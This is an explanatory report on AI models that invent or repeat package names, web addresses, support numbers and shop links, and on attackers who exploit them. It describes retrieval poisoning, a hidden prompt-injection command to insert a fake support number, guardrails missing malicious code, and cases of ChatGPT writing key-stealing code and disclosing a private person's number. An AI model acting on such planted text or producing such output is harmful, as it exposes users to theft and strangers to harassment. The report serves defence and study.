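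An attacker could not register all 104 names. Four of the npm names are in Ember's scope, and they account for 148 of the 209 npm mentions. The security company Socket judged the other 12 open to registration. PyPI's security team reported that 41 names from the earlier, longer list could be registered under its rules, but did not say which, so nobody outside PyPI knows how many of the current 88 an attacker could register.

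### Smaller models on people's own machines

Models that people run on their own computers are usually much smaller than the five that Churilov tested. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports results for eight small models in four programming languages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) invented 39.2% of the packages it named. A version with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% in Python, 10.2% in JavaScript, 24.4% in Ruby and 44.8% in Rust. Within each model family, the rates were 16 to 21 percentage points lower for the larger models.

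These rates depend heavily on how a study collects and counts names. The lowest rate Spracklen and colleagues measured for any open model was 13.63%, for a DeepSeek model about the same size as the smaller one. The newer figures for the smaller model are 35.6% in Python and 30.0% in JavaScript. If the two are the same model, differences in method must account for nearly all of the gap.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on an ordinary computer. When it kept producing suspicious names, they passed the request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Their detector flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%), but only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so about 11% of all the names did not exist. Even this lower rate is a poor guide to normal use, because Raj and Sahu wrote 105 of the requests to provoke mistakes. In the worst category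 of those requests, the smaller model failed to reach an answer with no flagged names 73% of the time, but it always reached one in some categories of ordinary coding tasks.

Raj and Sahu describe the flagged names that do exist as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they had not checked them all, and their detector relied largely on the number of maintainers, which PyPI mostly doesn't publish. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the names and found a package under each. One was tabula, which formats text tables and had its last release in November 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py. The model confused two real packages, which is a nuisance and could be a risk, but it isn't slopsquatting because nobody registered tabula to trap chatbot users.

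Ten of the requests asked for a made-up package by name. The smaller model accepted the made-up name in only one case, switched to a similar name in three, and suggested a real package in six. This is a better result than in the npm example from *Refusing the Impossible*, where nearly every model accepted the made-up package, but ten requests are too few to show much.

The larger Llama model, used as a backup, failed on 71 of the 85 requests it received, often with the same invented names. Raj and Sahu blame the models' common origin and recommend a backup from another family, but they didn't test one. Such a backup might also have failed on many of these requests, because they were the hardest ones.

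### Who registers invented names

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1.1%, were registered between the April 2026 tests and early November.

An accident made it possible to test whether publishing invented names attracts squatters. On 29 April, Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket in confidence, and the next day mistakenly put it in a public repository, where it stayed until November. The paper's earlier versions also printed a few of the names. If squatters look for such lists, they should have registered more of the public names than of the others.

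Someone had registered 1 of the 104 public names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. Before checking the registries, Churilov had chosen a stricter comparison, between the public names and names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency. In that comparison, 0 of 87 public names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones had been registered. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for the public names to 2.5 points higher.

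This is only partly reassuring. With so few names, the test could reliably detect only an increase as large as one from about 1% to 10.5%. The archived copy of the list was downloaded just 20 times, so perhaps hardly any squatters saw it. A list that circulated on a criminal forum could have a different effect.

The 1% may include registrations that had nothing to do with AI, since many invented names are sensible names for software and honest developers publish new packages every day. Estimating how many would require a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had suggested, and the study has none.

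Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the 25 packages. Of the other three, one was empty, and its publisher described it as a reservation. Another, whose name the paper had printed, contained no code. The third had contained malware, and npm had replaced it with a placeholder.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, thirteen on npm and ten on PyPI. The registries had removed all of the malicious packages. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them. That seems less true of the npm names, which npm itself now holds. There is no evidence that the original attackers got the names from a model. Attackers trying to deceive developers and models guessing at a name will both arrive at names that sound right.

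### Why the rates don't multiply

Roughly 4% of the packages that the five models named did not exist, someone registered about 1% of the invented names, and one of the 25 registrations is known to have contained malware. Multiplying these figures gives a nearly meaningless estimate that about 2 in every 100,000 package mentions would lead to malware.

The first rate counts mentions and the second counts distinct names, so multiplying them can be misleading. Suppose a model mentions packages 1,000 times and 40 of those mentions are inventions, with one invented name appearing 30 times and ten others once each. If a squatter registers one of these 11 names, multiplying 4% by one in 11 gives 3.6 dangerous mentions per 1,000. The actual number is 30 if the squatter registered the popular name and one if not. The names models actually invent are almost as unevenly distributed, and an attacker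 who has watched a model will prefer the popular ones.

A malicious package endangers people only between its upload and its removal, which may be a few days, while the registration rate covers six months. Many mentions never lead to an installation, because the developer reads the code without running it or notices something odd. But a developer may make thousands of requests a year, and an agent may install packages without anyone checking. The test requests are also not a sample of what people ask. A usable estimate would need records of what developers installed after a model's suggestion, which neither study includes.

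### Tests, campaigns and a near miss

Nobody appears to have documented a complete slopsquatting attack, in which a criminal registers a package name because models invent it and someone then installs the malware on a model's advice. There is good evidence for some of these steps, though much of it comes from researchers' own packages.

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered an npm package name before an attacker could. The name combines those of two real programming tools, and nobody had planted it deliberately. It had spread to 237 repositories through AI-written instructions for coding agents, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026). Aikido reports that real agents were trying to run the package.

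Other researchers looked at llms.txt files, which companies put on their websites for AI systems to read. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* reports that they scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and large companies and found 120 sites whose files pointed to unregistered packages or domains. The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that only reported back. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed, according to MalwareTips' *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. This is strong evidence that machines inside companies install packages from documentation under names nobody had claimed, but weaker evidence that AI models invented those names, because some may have come from typing errors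 or from packages that had since been renamed.

PhantomRaven is the campaign that people most often describe as slopsquatting. Koi Security reported in October 2025 that 126 npm packages with over 86,000 downloads were secretly collecting data from developers' machines. Koi said whoever made the packages had chosen names that AI models invent, but it gave no test in which a model produced one. Many were the names of real add-ons without their usual prefix, such as "eslint-plugin-". ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, has long let people omit that prefix in its settings, so a person could easily omit it by mistake when installing an add-on.

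The intent behind the packages is also in doubt. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, identified 88 more packages. The person behind them, who had already removed the code that collected data, then contacted Endor Labs, denied any malicious intent and said the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj found no sign that the packages had taken passwords or other secrets, but they object that the packages gathered far more data than a test needs and were never labelled as research.

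A campaign in August 2026 was plainly malicious, but its connection to AI is doubtful. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 components. A researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *Nearly 800 Malicious npm Packages Deliver Cross-Platform RAT and Infostealer* (2026) said that the names appeared to be slopsquatted "or randomly generated", and only slopsquatting would link them to names invented by AI models.

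The report closest to a real attack is also from August. Churchill, drawing on an article in The Register, writes that a coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The agent had made up the name, and an attacker had already registered it and uploaded malware under it. Softjourn requires staff to check any package that an AI recommends. The engineer found a repository only a few days old with almost no downloads, and didn't install the package. Churchill does not name the package or explain how anyone knew that the agent had invented the name rather than found the attacker's package somewhere.

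The evidence on that point is better for the one malicious npm package that Churilov reports, because a model had produced the package's name before the malware record appeared. But whoever uploaded the package may have thought of the name independently, and there is no record of anyone installing it because a model suggested it.

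## Wrong and malicious web addresses from a model's memory

A model that answers without searching the web can invent a domain, much as it invents a package name, or repeat a real scam address from its training data. An invented domain is usually harmless until somebody registers it, but a scam address is dangerous as soon as the user has it.

It is often hard to tell from the address alone which of these happened, because a criminal may have registered a domain that the model had never seen but would have guessed anyway.

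### Asking where to log in

Netcraft sells protection against phishing, the use of fake pages to collect passwords and payment details. Its researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using words a customer might use. In one version, the user had lost a bookmark and wanted the login site. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (full site names, such as help.example.com). The brands did not control 34% of these hostnames, according to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*.

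Netcraft's breakdown shows that this figure is a share of the 97 registrable domains behind the hostnames. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (July 2025) wrongly repeated it as a share of the hostnames themselves. The correct brands owned 64 of the domains. Another 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but not in use) or without content, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. None of the 97 was a phishing site.

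Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the models gave it, so they don't support its conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave the right domain in 99 answers and a wrong one in the hundredth, half of its distinct domains would be wrong but only 1% of its answers. Not all of the 28 inactive domains were available to register, since a parked domain already has an owner and a stranger would have to buy it.

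Netcraft reports that the models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global brands. It gives no figures, but this result would be expected if models mostly get rare facts wrong. Netcraft has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a detection service that it advertises at the end of the article. The models it tested are now well over a year old.

### Newer measurements

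Later tests produced quite different rates, mainly because researchers asked the models for different things. When Chiba and colleagues asked models for brands' official domains, most of the answers were right. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked for exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. Without web search, the share of domains that belonged to the brand averaged 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

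The newest Claude model in the test did worst, but its accuracy varied by brand. For some well-known brands, every domain it listed was right, while for brands such as Roblox and TikTok it made domains up. All the models had trouble with brands that own few domains. But unlike a customer's request for one login page, the prompt required 50 domains and no explanation, so a model could only complete the list for a brand with fewer than 50 by inventing some.

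In June 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting*, a far larger test that covered 913 brands with 685,339 prompts. The researchers designed the prompts to make the models invent addresses, for example by asking for a company's "administrative dashboard" as though it had a public one. Two unnamed small commercial models from 2025 produced 2.1 million different addresses, 37.28% of which did not exist.

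Most of the dead addresses were fairly harmless. In 89% of them, the model had made up a page or a subdomain on a domain that somebody already held. The other 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, were on unregistered domains. They make up about 4% of everything the models produced, and they are the part that a stranger could exploit. (Unit 42 also says that around 250,000 invented domains were free to register. The two counts don't fit together, because 87,630 addresses can't contain more than 87,630 domains.)

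The model with the lower overall error rate was the riskier one, because it produced more addresses on unregistered domains, which an attacker could register. Of the first model's addresses, 27.5% did not exist, compared with 44.6% for the other model, but a fifth of the first model's dead addresses were on unregistered domains. That is about 5.5% of all the addresses it produced, above the 4% average for the two models together.

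Unit 42 then watched for registrations of the invented domains. On 8 March 2026 both models had produced addresses on a domain that resembled a national postal service's shopping site, even at a setting with very little randomness. On 31 March someone registered it and put up a phishing site that collected card details and identity documents. Files on the server showed that the attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker, like its own researchers, found the domain through a model's predictions. The evidence it describes shows that the assistant helped copy the real shop and write the code, but doesn't show that it chose the name.

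In another case, a criminal registered a domain in April 2025 that imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced the same one. This suggests a simpler explanation. Combosquatters and models make similar names, so some matches will happen without any attacker consulting a model. Unit 42 describes six cases from a very long watch list and doesn't say how often criminals register similar names that no model had suggested. A customer who gets such an address from a chatbot is in equal danger whether or not the attacker used a model to choose it.

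### Invented addresses in code

A wrong address in a program can do harm without anyone clicking on it, because the program contacts it automatically. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) put each of 104,782 programming questions based on Stack Overflow to four models in four ways. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, all old by now. When an address in the code didn't respond, the researchers asked a registrar whether anyone could register or buy the domain. Depending on the model, 1.67% to 3.35% of the domains were available.

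Some of these domains had once been real. GPT-4o mini, for instance, referred to a domain once associated with an npm package that people still download 433 times a week. The domain had expired and was for sale, so the model had presumably learned a real association that was now out of date. An expired domain may be more useful to an attacker than an invented one, because old pages and programs still send visitors to it.

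Missing files on working domains were much more common, at 13% to 23% of the outside resources in the code. A missing file can break a program, but a stranger can't put anything in its place.

The models invented GitHub accounts more often than domains. Between 5.83% and 18.04% of the accounts in their code did not exist. The worst results came from requests for automated GitHub workflows, which can download and run plugins from other people's repositories. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins the models named could not be found, and 15% to 35% of the accounts behind the missing plugins were open to a takeover. One Llama model recommended 26 plugins under a single account that didn't exist, so a stranger could have gained control of all 26 by registering that account.

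Models with web search still invent addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that 3% to 13% of the addresses these models cited had probably never existed.

### A stolen wallet

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a token. *Scam2Prompt* recounts the conversation, which the trader later published. ChatGPT first wrote a script for Ethereum, which was the wrong blockchain, and after a correction wrote a harmless general one for Solana. The trader then added that the script had to buy from pump.fun, a popular trading site. Pump.fun had no official service that a program could call to do this. ChatGPT nevertheless wrote code that sent the private key for the trader's wallet to a service on a domain belonging to criminals.

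Anyone who has a wallet's private key controls everything in the wallet. Legitimate services of this kind never ask for it, because the user's own software can sign a transaction and send only the signature. The trader's script had errors at first, which he fixed with ChatGPT over several rounds. Within 30 minutes after he ran the finished version, the thieves had taken everything in the wallet, about $2,500.

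The fake service was part of a larger campaign. Netcraft found blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories promoting it, some under fake accounts with photos, biographies and a history of coding. At least five people had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of being written with AI coding tools. The service's documentation also used nearly the same words as the trader's request, and there was no official service to compete with it.

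The trader reported the conversation to OpenAI and the repository to GitHub, which quickly removed it, according to heise's *ChatGPT*. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reported that the founder of the security firm SlowMist warned of criminals planting harmful code in training data. That may have happened here, but *Scam2Prompt*, which also treats the theft as a training-data problem, doesn't establish whether the address came from ChatGPT's training data or from a web search.

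The theft is also an imperfect example of a danger that a model can't detect from text. The domain name didn't show who held it, but the code visibly sent a private key to someone else's server. A model can learn from text alone that this is a bad idea, whoever runs the server.

### Coding requests made from scam pages

*Scam2Prompt*, a 2026 paper by University of Toronto researchers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, examines whether the theft was an isolated case. The researchers started with 187,555 known phishing addresses listed by the wallet maker MetaMask and 119,828 listed by the security company PhishFort. Most of the sites were gone, but 28,570 pages were still readable.

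Three language models turned the text of these pages into about 265,000 short programming requests. A page that offered a trading service, for example, might lead to a request for a script that trades through such a service. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a program for each request, without web search. The researchers extracted the web addresses from the programs and looked them up in three services that track malicious sites, including Google Safe Browsing. They counted a program as malicious if any of the three services flagged an address in it.

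An average of 4.24% of programs were malicious across the 12 pairings of a model that wrote requests with a model that wrote code, with each pairing weighted equally. The rates for individual pairings ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%. Of all 1.06 million programs combined, 4.15% were malicious.

Neither figure measures how often this happens to ordinary developers. The requests read like ordinary ones, but the researchers had models write each one from a scam page, with instructions to make it lead back to that page. A developer who asks for a program to sort a list of names runs practically none of this risk.

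Of the 3,150 requests that led all four models to write malicious code, 1,991 named a known scam address or domain. In those cases the model may have taken the address or domain from the user. The paper doesn't separate these cases out of the 4.24%, so the rate for memory alone is unknown.

Other requests may already contain most of the address. The paper's worked example asks for a script that uses a Bitcoin mixing service whose name is a domain name. All four models wrote addresses under that domain. When the researchers later gave the same request to Grok Code Fast 1, it added a comment that the address was assumed and that the user should check it. This looks more like a guess based on the request than a memory of a scam.

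The researchers believe that scam pages have contaminated the training data of every company's models, citing 2,029 malicious domains that all four models produced. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four models received the same requests. A domain named in a request can appear in all four programs whatever the models learned in training.

### A benchmark selected for failure

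The researchers built a smaller set of requests for testing other models from the 3,150 requests on which all four models had failed, about 1.2% of the total. They kept all 1,159 that named no scam address and a random 400 of the rest, then removed 182 that weren't real coding tasks. That left 1,377 requests, of which 1,035 name no scam address and 342 do. Roughly half involve cryptocurrency, and the others include online shops, investment and collecting data from websites.

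Seven models from 2025 wrote malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of these requests.

| Model | Malicious, all requests | Malicious, requests naming no scam address | Stopped by the model's content filter | Malicious, completed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
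| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

These figures are not comparable with the 4.24%, so they do not show that models got ten times worse. The paper calls the set a stress test and warns against reading the rates as estimates for normal use. The researchers chose requests that the four earlier models fail on, so those models have a 100% failure rate on the set by construction.

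A repeat test shows how much the selection of requests matters. In November 2025, about two months after the first test, the researchers repeated the requests to GPT-4o, and its rate fell from 100% to 50.04%. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model. Chance could also explain some of the drop, since a request that led to a malicious address once won't necessarily do so again. For the same reason, the newer models' rates below 50% are not evidence of progress.

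The set still provides evidence that failures carry over from one model to another. Five of the seven models from other companies failed on more than a third of the same requests, which would be unlikely if the earlier failures were peculiar to the original four models. For six of the seven, the failure rate was slightly higher when the request named no scam address, so accepting addresses from users can't fully explain the failures.

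The programs written for those 1,035 requests contained 1,853 different malicious domains. The two original lists included 748 of them. The other 1,105 were new to the researchers, though many of the new addresses no longer worked when they checked. MetaMask has added 62 domains from the whole project to its list. A model might have learned the unlisted domains from scam pages that nobody had reported, or it might have guessed names that criminals had also thought of. The study can't show which happened, so it is reasonable to think the models were repeating domains they had learned in many cases, but this is unproved for most.

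Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate is largely due to its content filter, which stopped 553 of the 1,377 requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, Gemini wrote malicious code for 22.3% and GPT-5 for 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter stopped half of the requests that named a scam address and 37% of those that didn't. The requests that didn't name one were apparently innocent coding requests, so the filter probably also blocks many requests from honest users. It is unclear how many, because the study had no matching set of requests unconnected with scams.

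Changing the prompt made little difference to GPT-4o, which failed on about 50% of the requests whether it got plain instructions, worked examples or instructions to break the task into steps. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the smallest had the lowest failure rate (34.9%, against about 41% for the other two). It also wrote shorter programs, and fewer of them contained any web address, so its lower rate may come from being less capable rather than more careful.

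### What the filters caught

If guardrails judge wording, but the danger depends on who controls an address, they can be expected to let nearly all of these programs through. In the most direct test of this idea so far, the researchers ran three guardrails on the malicious programs from the seven newer models.

| Guardrail | Requests flagged | Malicious programs flagged | Flagged when shown both together |
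|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 9 of 1,377 (0.7%) | 0 of 3,452 | 6 of 3,452 (0.2%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88 of 1,377 (6.4%) | 291 of 3,452 (8.43%) | 517 of 3,452 (15.0%) |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0 of 1,377 | 8 of 3,441 (0.2%) | Not reported |

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, which the researchers combined with one of NVIDIA's safety models. It caught at most 0.7% of any one model's malicious programs and none at all from three of the models. (Its total is slightly lower because the paper's counts for the individual models add up to 3,441.)

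A defender of these filters could reply that the test is unfair because nobody built them to check addresses. A tidy program that contacts a trading service contains none of the kinds of harm that OpenAI's moderation filter looks for.

The reply is fair for OpenAI's filter, but less so for NeMo Guardrails. The researchers picked NeMo Guardrails because its safety model had been trained on categories such as fraud and malware, and they added another category to its instructions for the use of a scam service or website. It still missed more than 99% of the programs, and it classified all eight that it caught as criminal planning. The added category didn't identify which websites were scams.

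The result shows that a developer who puts one of these filters behind a coding assistant gets almost no protection against malicious addresses, even after asking for it, as the argument about text and control predicts. It doesn't show that the filters are badly made. It is also much weaker evidence about the models' own safety training, because the filters are separate programs that only read the finished code.

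The test also lacks a control group of harmless programs. Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43% of the malicious programs, but it had also flagged 6.4% of the requests, most of which named no scam address. It may have been reacting to subjects such as cryptocurrency. A better test would run the filter on each malicious program and on a copy with the scam address replaced by a legitimate one. If Llama Guard flagged both versions equally often, the scam addresses would not account for any of the 8.43%.

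### Telling a model to check

The researchers also gave GPT-4o a web search tool and told it to verify that the addresses in its code were safe, and to return only a warning if they weren't. The share of requests that produced malicious programs fell from 50.04% (689 of 1,377) to 29.41% (405). The model returned the warning 208 times. The improvement was about the same whether or not the request named a scam address.

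This is a much bigger effect than any of the guardrails had, and it came from a model with a search tool. However, the researchers didn't test the instruction without the tool, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the reminder to check and how much from the search results.

The remaining 29.41% had several causes. Sometimes the search found nothing and the model used the address anyway. Sometimes the pages it found didn't clearly identify the scam, which is to be expected when scammers write much of the online material about their own service. And sometimes the model had relevant evidence but still didn't refuse.

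The researchers recommend that software check every address against a list of known scams before the user sees the code. Their benchmark can't measure how well this would work, because the lists they used to identify malicious addresses would necessarily catch all of them.

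## Fake support numbers and shops taken from search results

A model that searches the web can find phone numbers and shops that are newer than its training data. But its answer then depends on the pages it finds, and scammers write some of them. In 2026, security researchers, consumer advocates and journalists reported false support numbers and fake shops in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI search and similar products.

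### How several pages become one answer

When a user asks one of these products for an airline's phone number, software first turns the question into one or more web searches. It picks out passages that seem relevant from the resulting pages and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary search results, work broadly this way.

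Suppose ExampleCorp's real support number appears only on its contact page, and a scammer has put a false number on forty pages. If a model's search returns five passages, four of them from the scammer, the model's input contains the false number next to the words "ExampleCorp customer service" four times and the real number once. The model may well give the false number, and it can link to four pages that support it.

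Agreement between web pages on a support number is normally good evidence if different people wrote them independently. If four people each copied the number from a bill, and each had a 5% chance of getting it wrong, they would very rarely all make the same mistake. But if one person wrote all four pages, they are no better evidence than one page. The text of a page rarely shows who wrote it, so a model can't easily tell a number that many people have confirmed from one that a single scammer has repeated.

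Gizmodo reported that the security company Aurascape found planted support numbers in answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and in AI Overviews. Scammers had put the numbers in Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, according to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number*. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd, quoted in Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), calls this "a game of numbers" in which the algorithms will repeat fake information if enough of it is online.

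Brumley blames training, and says that AI can't unlearn bad data. That may be true of a model that answers from its training alone. If a product retrieves sources when a user asks a question, removing the false pages should keep the number out of later answers, provided no copies remain. News reports often conflate the two explanations, although they require different fixes.

A scammer may not need many pages. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a technology journalist used one page on his own website to get several major search products to describe him as the best hot-dog eater in his profession. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, models recommended a company that did not exist in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). These false claims were easy to spread because nobody had written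 anything to contradict them. Faking an airline's phone number is harder because the real number is also on the web, so the fake one has to appear more often or rank higher in search results.

Scammers can also hide instructions to the model in the text it reads. Jikguard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses* gives the example of a hidden command for Google's Gemini to include a fake support number in its summary. This attack, known as prompt injection, depends on the model following an instruction, whereas a planted number only has to look like an ordinary fact.

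### Dark Sourcery

In September 2026, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz of Vigilance Security published research on a campaign they call Dark Sourcery. Their detection system had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Scammers impersonated airlines such as Delta, Lufthansa, United, Emirates and Qatar Airways, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo.

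NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) describes posts, PDF files, reviews and pages for fake support services, all written to rank well in search engines and AI products. ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes presented numbers or links from this material as a company's own. Globes adds that thousands of new posts appear every day on social media and on government and university websites. Some contain numbers written with unusual characters, which filters miss but models can still read. A number can remain available in archived copies after a website deletes the original post.

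The 374 brands are those that scammers targeted. Neither report gives the number of brands for which an AI product gave out a false number, or how often this happened. Scammers could have posted many false numbers for a brand online without any of them appearing in an AI product's answer.

A caller reaches a professional-sounding call centre that offers to do what the caller wanted, such as changing a flight. It then charges far more than the official fee or asks for card details. Neither report gives the number of victims or the total loss. A total would be hard to compile because a traveller who does get a new ticket may think the airline is expensive.

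The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who find security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the results were "not reproducible", since a model's answers vary between queries. Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted said nobody had broken into their systems, so they were neither able to fix the problem nor responsible for it.

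Google and OpenAI were deciding whether a report belonged in a programme for security flaws, much as Anthropic was when it told Spira and colleagues that its bug bounty excluded hallucinations. In the replies as reported, neither company said who should compensate a caller who has lost money, so Globes' headline goes too far in treating them as a denial of liability.

OpenAI's reason has some merit, because engineers can't easily confirm that they have fixed an answer that appears only some of the time. But some users still receive the false number. Researchers could meet the objection by asking the same question several hundred times and reporting how often a planted number appears. The press reports give no such rate. Lasker also says his team is working to close the gap it found, so the team may benefit if people regard the problem as serious.

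### Travellers who reached the wrong call centre

Marcia Hannon was arranging a trip from Boston to Geneva for six travellers in their seventies and eighties when Swiss International Air Lines changed one of their flights, leaving too little time to connect in Zurich. The phone number on the tickets was disconnected, and she was behind 47 other people in the queue for the airline's website chat. After more than an hour without moving up, she searched Google, called the number it displayed and got through at once.

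The man who answered offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He emailed a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo, and Hannon signed it. American Express then notified her of a $4,500 charge from WHOP, a digital marketplace unconnected with the airline. When Hannon reported the fraud, she learned that American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and had not approved it. Couch-Friedman (2026) tells the story in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, a column for the travel site The Points Guy.

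Couch-Friedman tells the story as an example of false numbers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. She says only that Google displayed the number, so it may have come from an AI answer or an ordinary result. Hannon had tried two official channels first, which shows why a person might trust a search result over them.

According to Couch-Friedman, scammers break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish PDF files there without the administrators noticing. If the source link points to a university's website, an ownership check would confirm that the university owns the domain but wouldn't show who wrote the file. Couch-Friedman says she regularly hears from travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a number that Google recommended, and that banks have become less willing to refund them.

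When The Washington Post asked about fake numbers in 2025, a Google spokesperson said the company had "taken action" on several of them and was working on improvements, according to Jikguard. OpenAI said many of the pages with fake numbers that ChatGPT had cited were no longer online. Removing a number helps people who would otherwise have seen it, but a scammer who can publish thousands of posts a day can quickly replace it.

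Companies without a support line are a special case, because any number a model gives for them is wrong. The Indian food delivery company Swiggy tells customers on its website that it has no official customer care phone lines. Google's AI Mode nevertheless listed numbers for it, after noting that Swiggy "primarily" resolves problems in its app, as Tech Edition (2025) found. A 65-year-old man had lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for a Swiggy call centre. (That report, too, doesn't establish that an AI answer supplied the number he called.)

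AI products rarely fail to give a phone number when asked for one. In a marketing agency's test, Perplexity and AI Mode each gave one 99% of the time and ChatGPT 97%, according to Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. Otherwise, they typically said that they lacked current information or that the company had no phone support, or sent the user to the brand's website.

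The 36% in Seer's title is the rate of incorrect phone numbers, not of scams. A number can be incorrect because it is out of date or belongs to another department.

### Wrong numbers without an attacker

Unlike a guessed package name, a guessed phone number often reaches somebody, because phone companies have already assigned many of the numbers that fit a country's format. In 2025 WhatsApp's AI assistant gave a private person's number to a user who wanted a train company's helpline. Nobody had planted the number, and the person who answered wasn't trying to deceive the caller.

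When a chatbot gives out a private person's phone number, the main victim may be the number's owner. The caller loses a few minutes, but the owner may get calls from strangers for as long as the model keeps giving out the number. A Reddit user quoted by the news site SOFX called Google's support forms "a complete dead end" and said the harassment continued daily. Google told MIT Technology Review that it has safeguards to keep personal information out of its AI features and that it reviews removal requests. Chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could also sometimes reveal private contact details. Gadget Review recounts that when reporters repeated one such query, ChatGPT refused at first and then supplied the number.

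These incidents include two different errors. One is giving a stranger's number as a train company's, and the other is disclosing a private person's number that the model recalls correctly but shouldn't share. Better fact-checking would prevent only the first.

False information that somebody has put online can also direct callers to innocent people. ProPublica reporter Justin Elliott was finishing a story when he came across an apparent multinational oil storage company. Its listed phone numbers matched those of a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and a gynaecology practice. Elliott (2026) explains in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* that the company was legally registered but its website was fictional, and that Google's AI answers had made it seem real. Calling the numbers would have exposed the fiction, but calling a scam call centre would not,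 because someone there answers in the airline's name.

A list of known scam numbers wouldn't include the caterer's number or the WhatsApp stranger's. Checking that a number exists wouldn't catch those two or the scam call centre's, since all three exist. Only comparing them with a number from the company itself would catch all three.

### Fake shops

A shopper who asks a chatbot where to buy a brand runs a similar risk. In November 2026 Podqi published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity that covered some 151 brands, from small ones to Lululemon and Birkenstock. Podqi asked ordinary questions, such as which websites are best for buying a brand or whether it ships abroad. Companies pay Podqi to find and remove fakes, so it gains if brands worry about the results.

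Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold knockoffs. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on The Verge's original report. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it.

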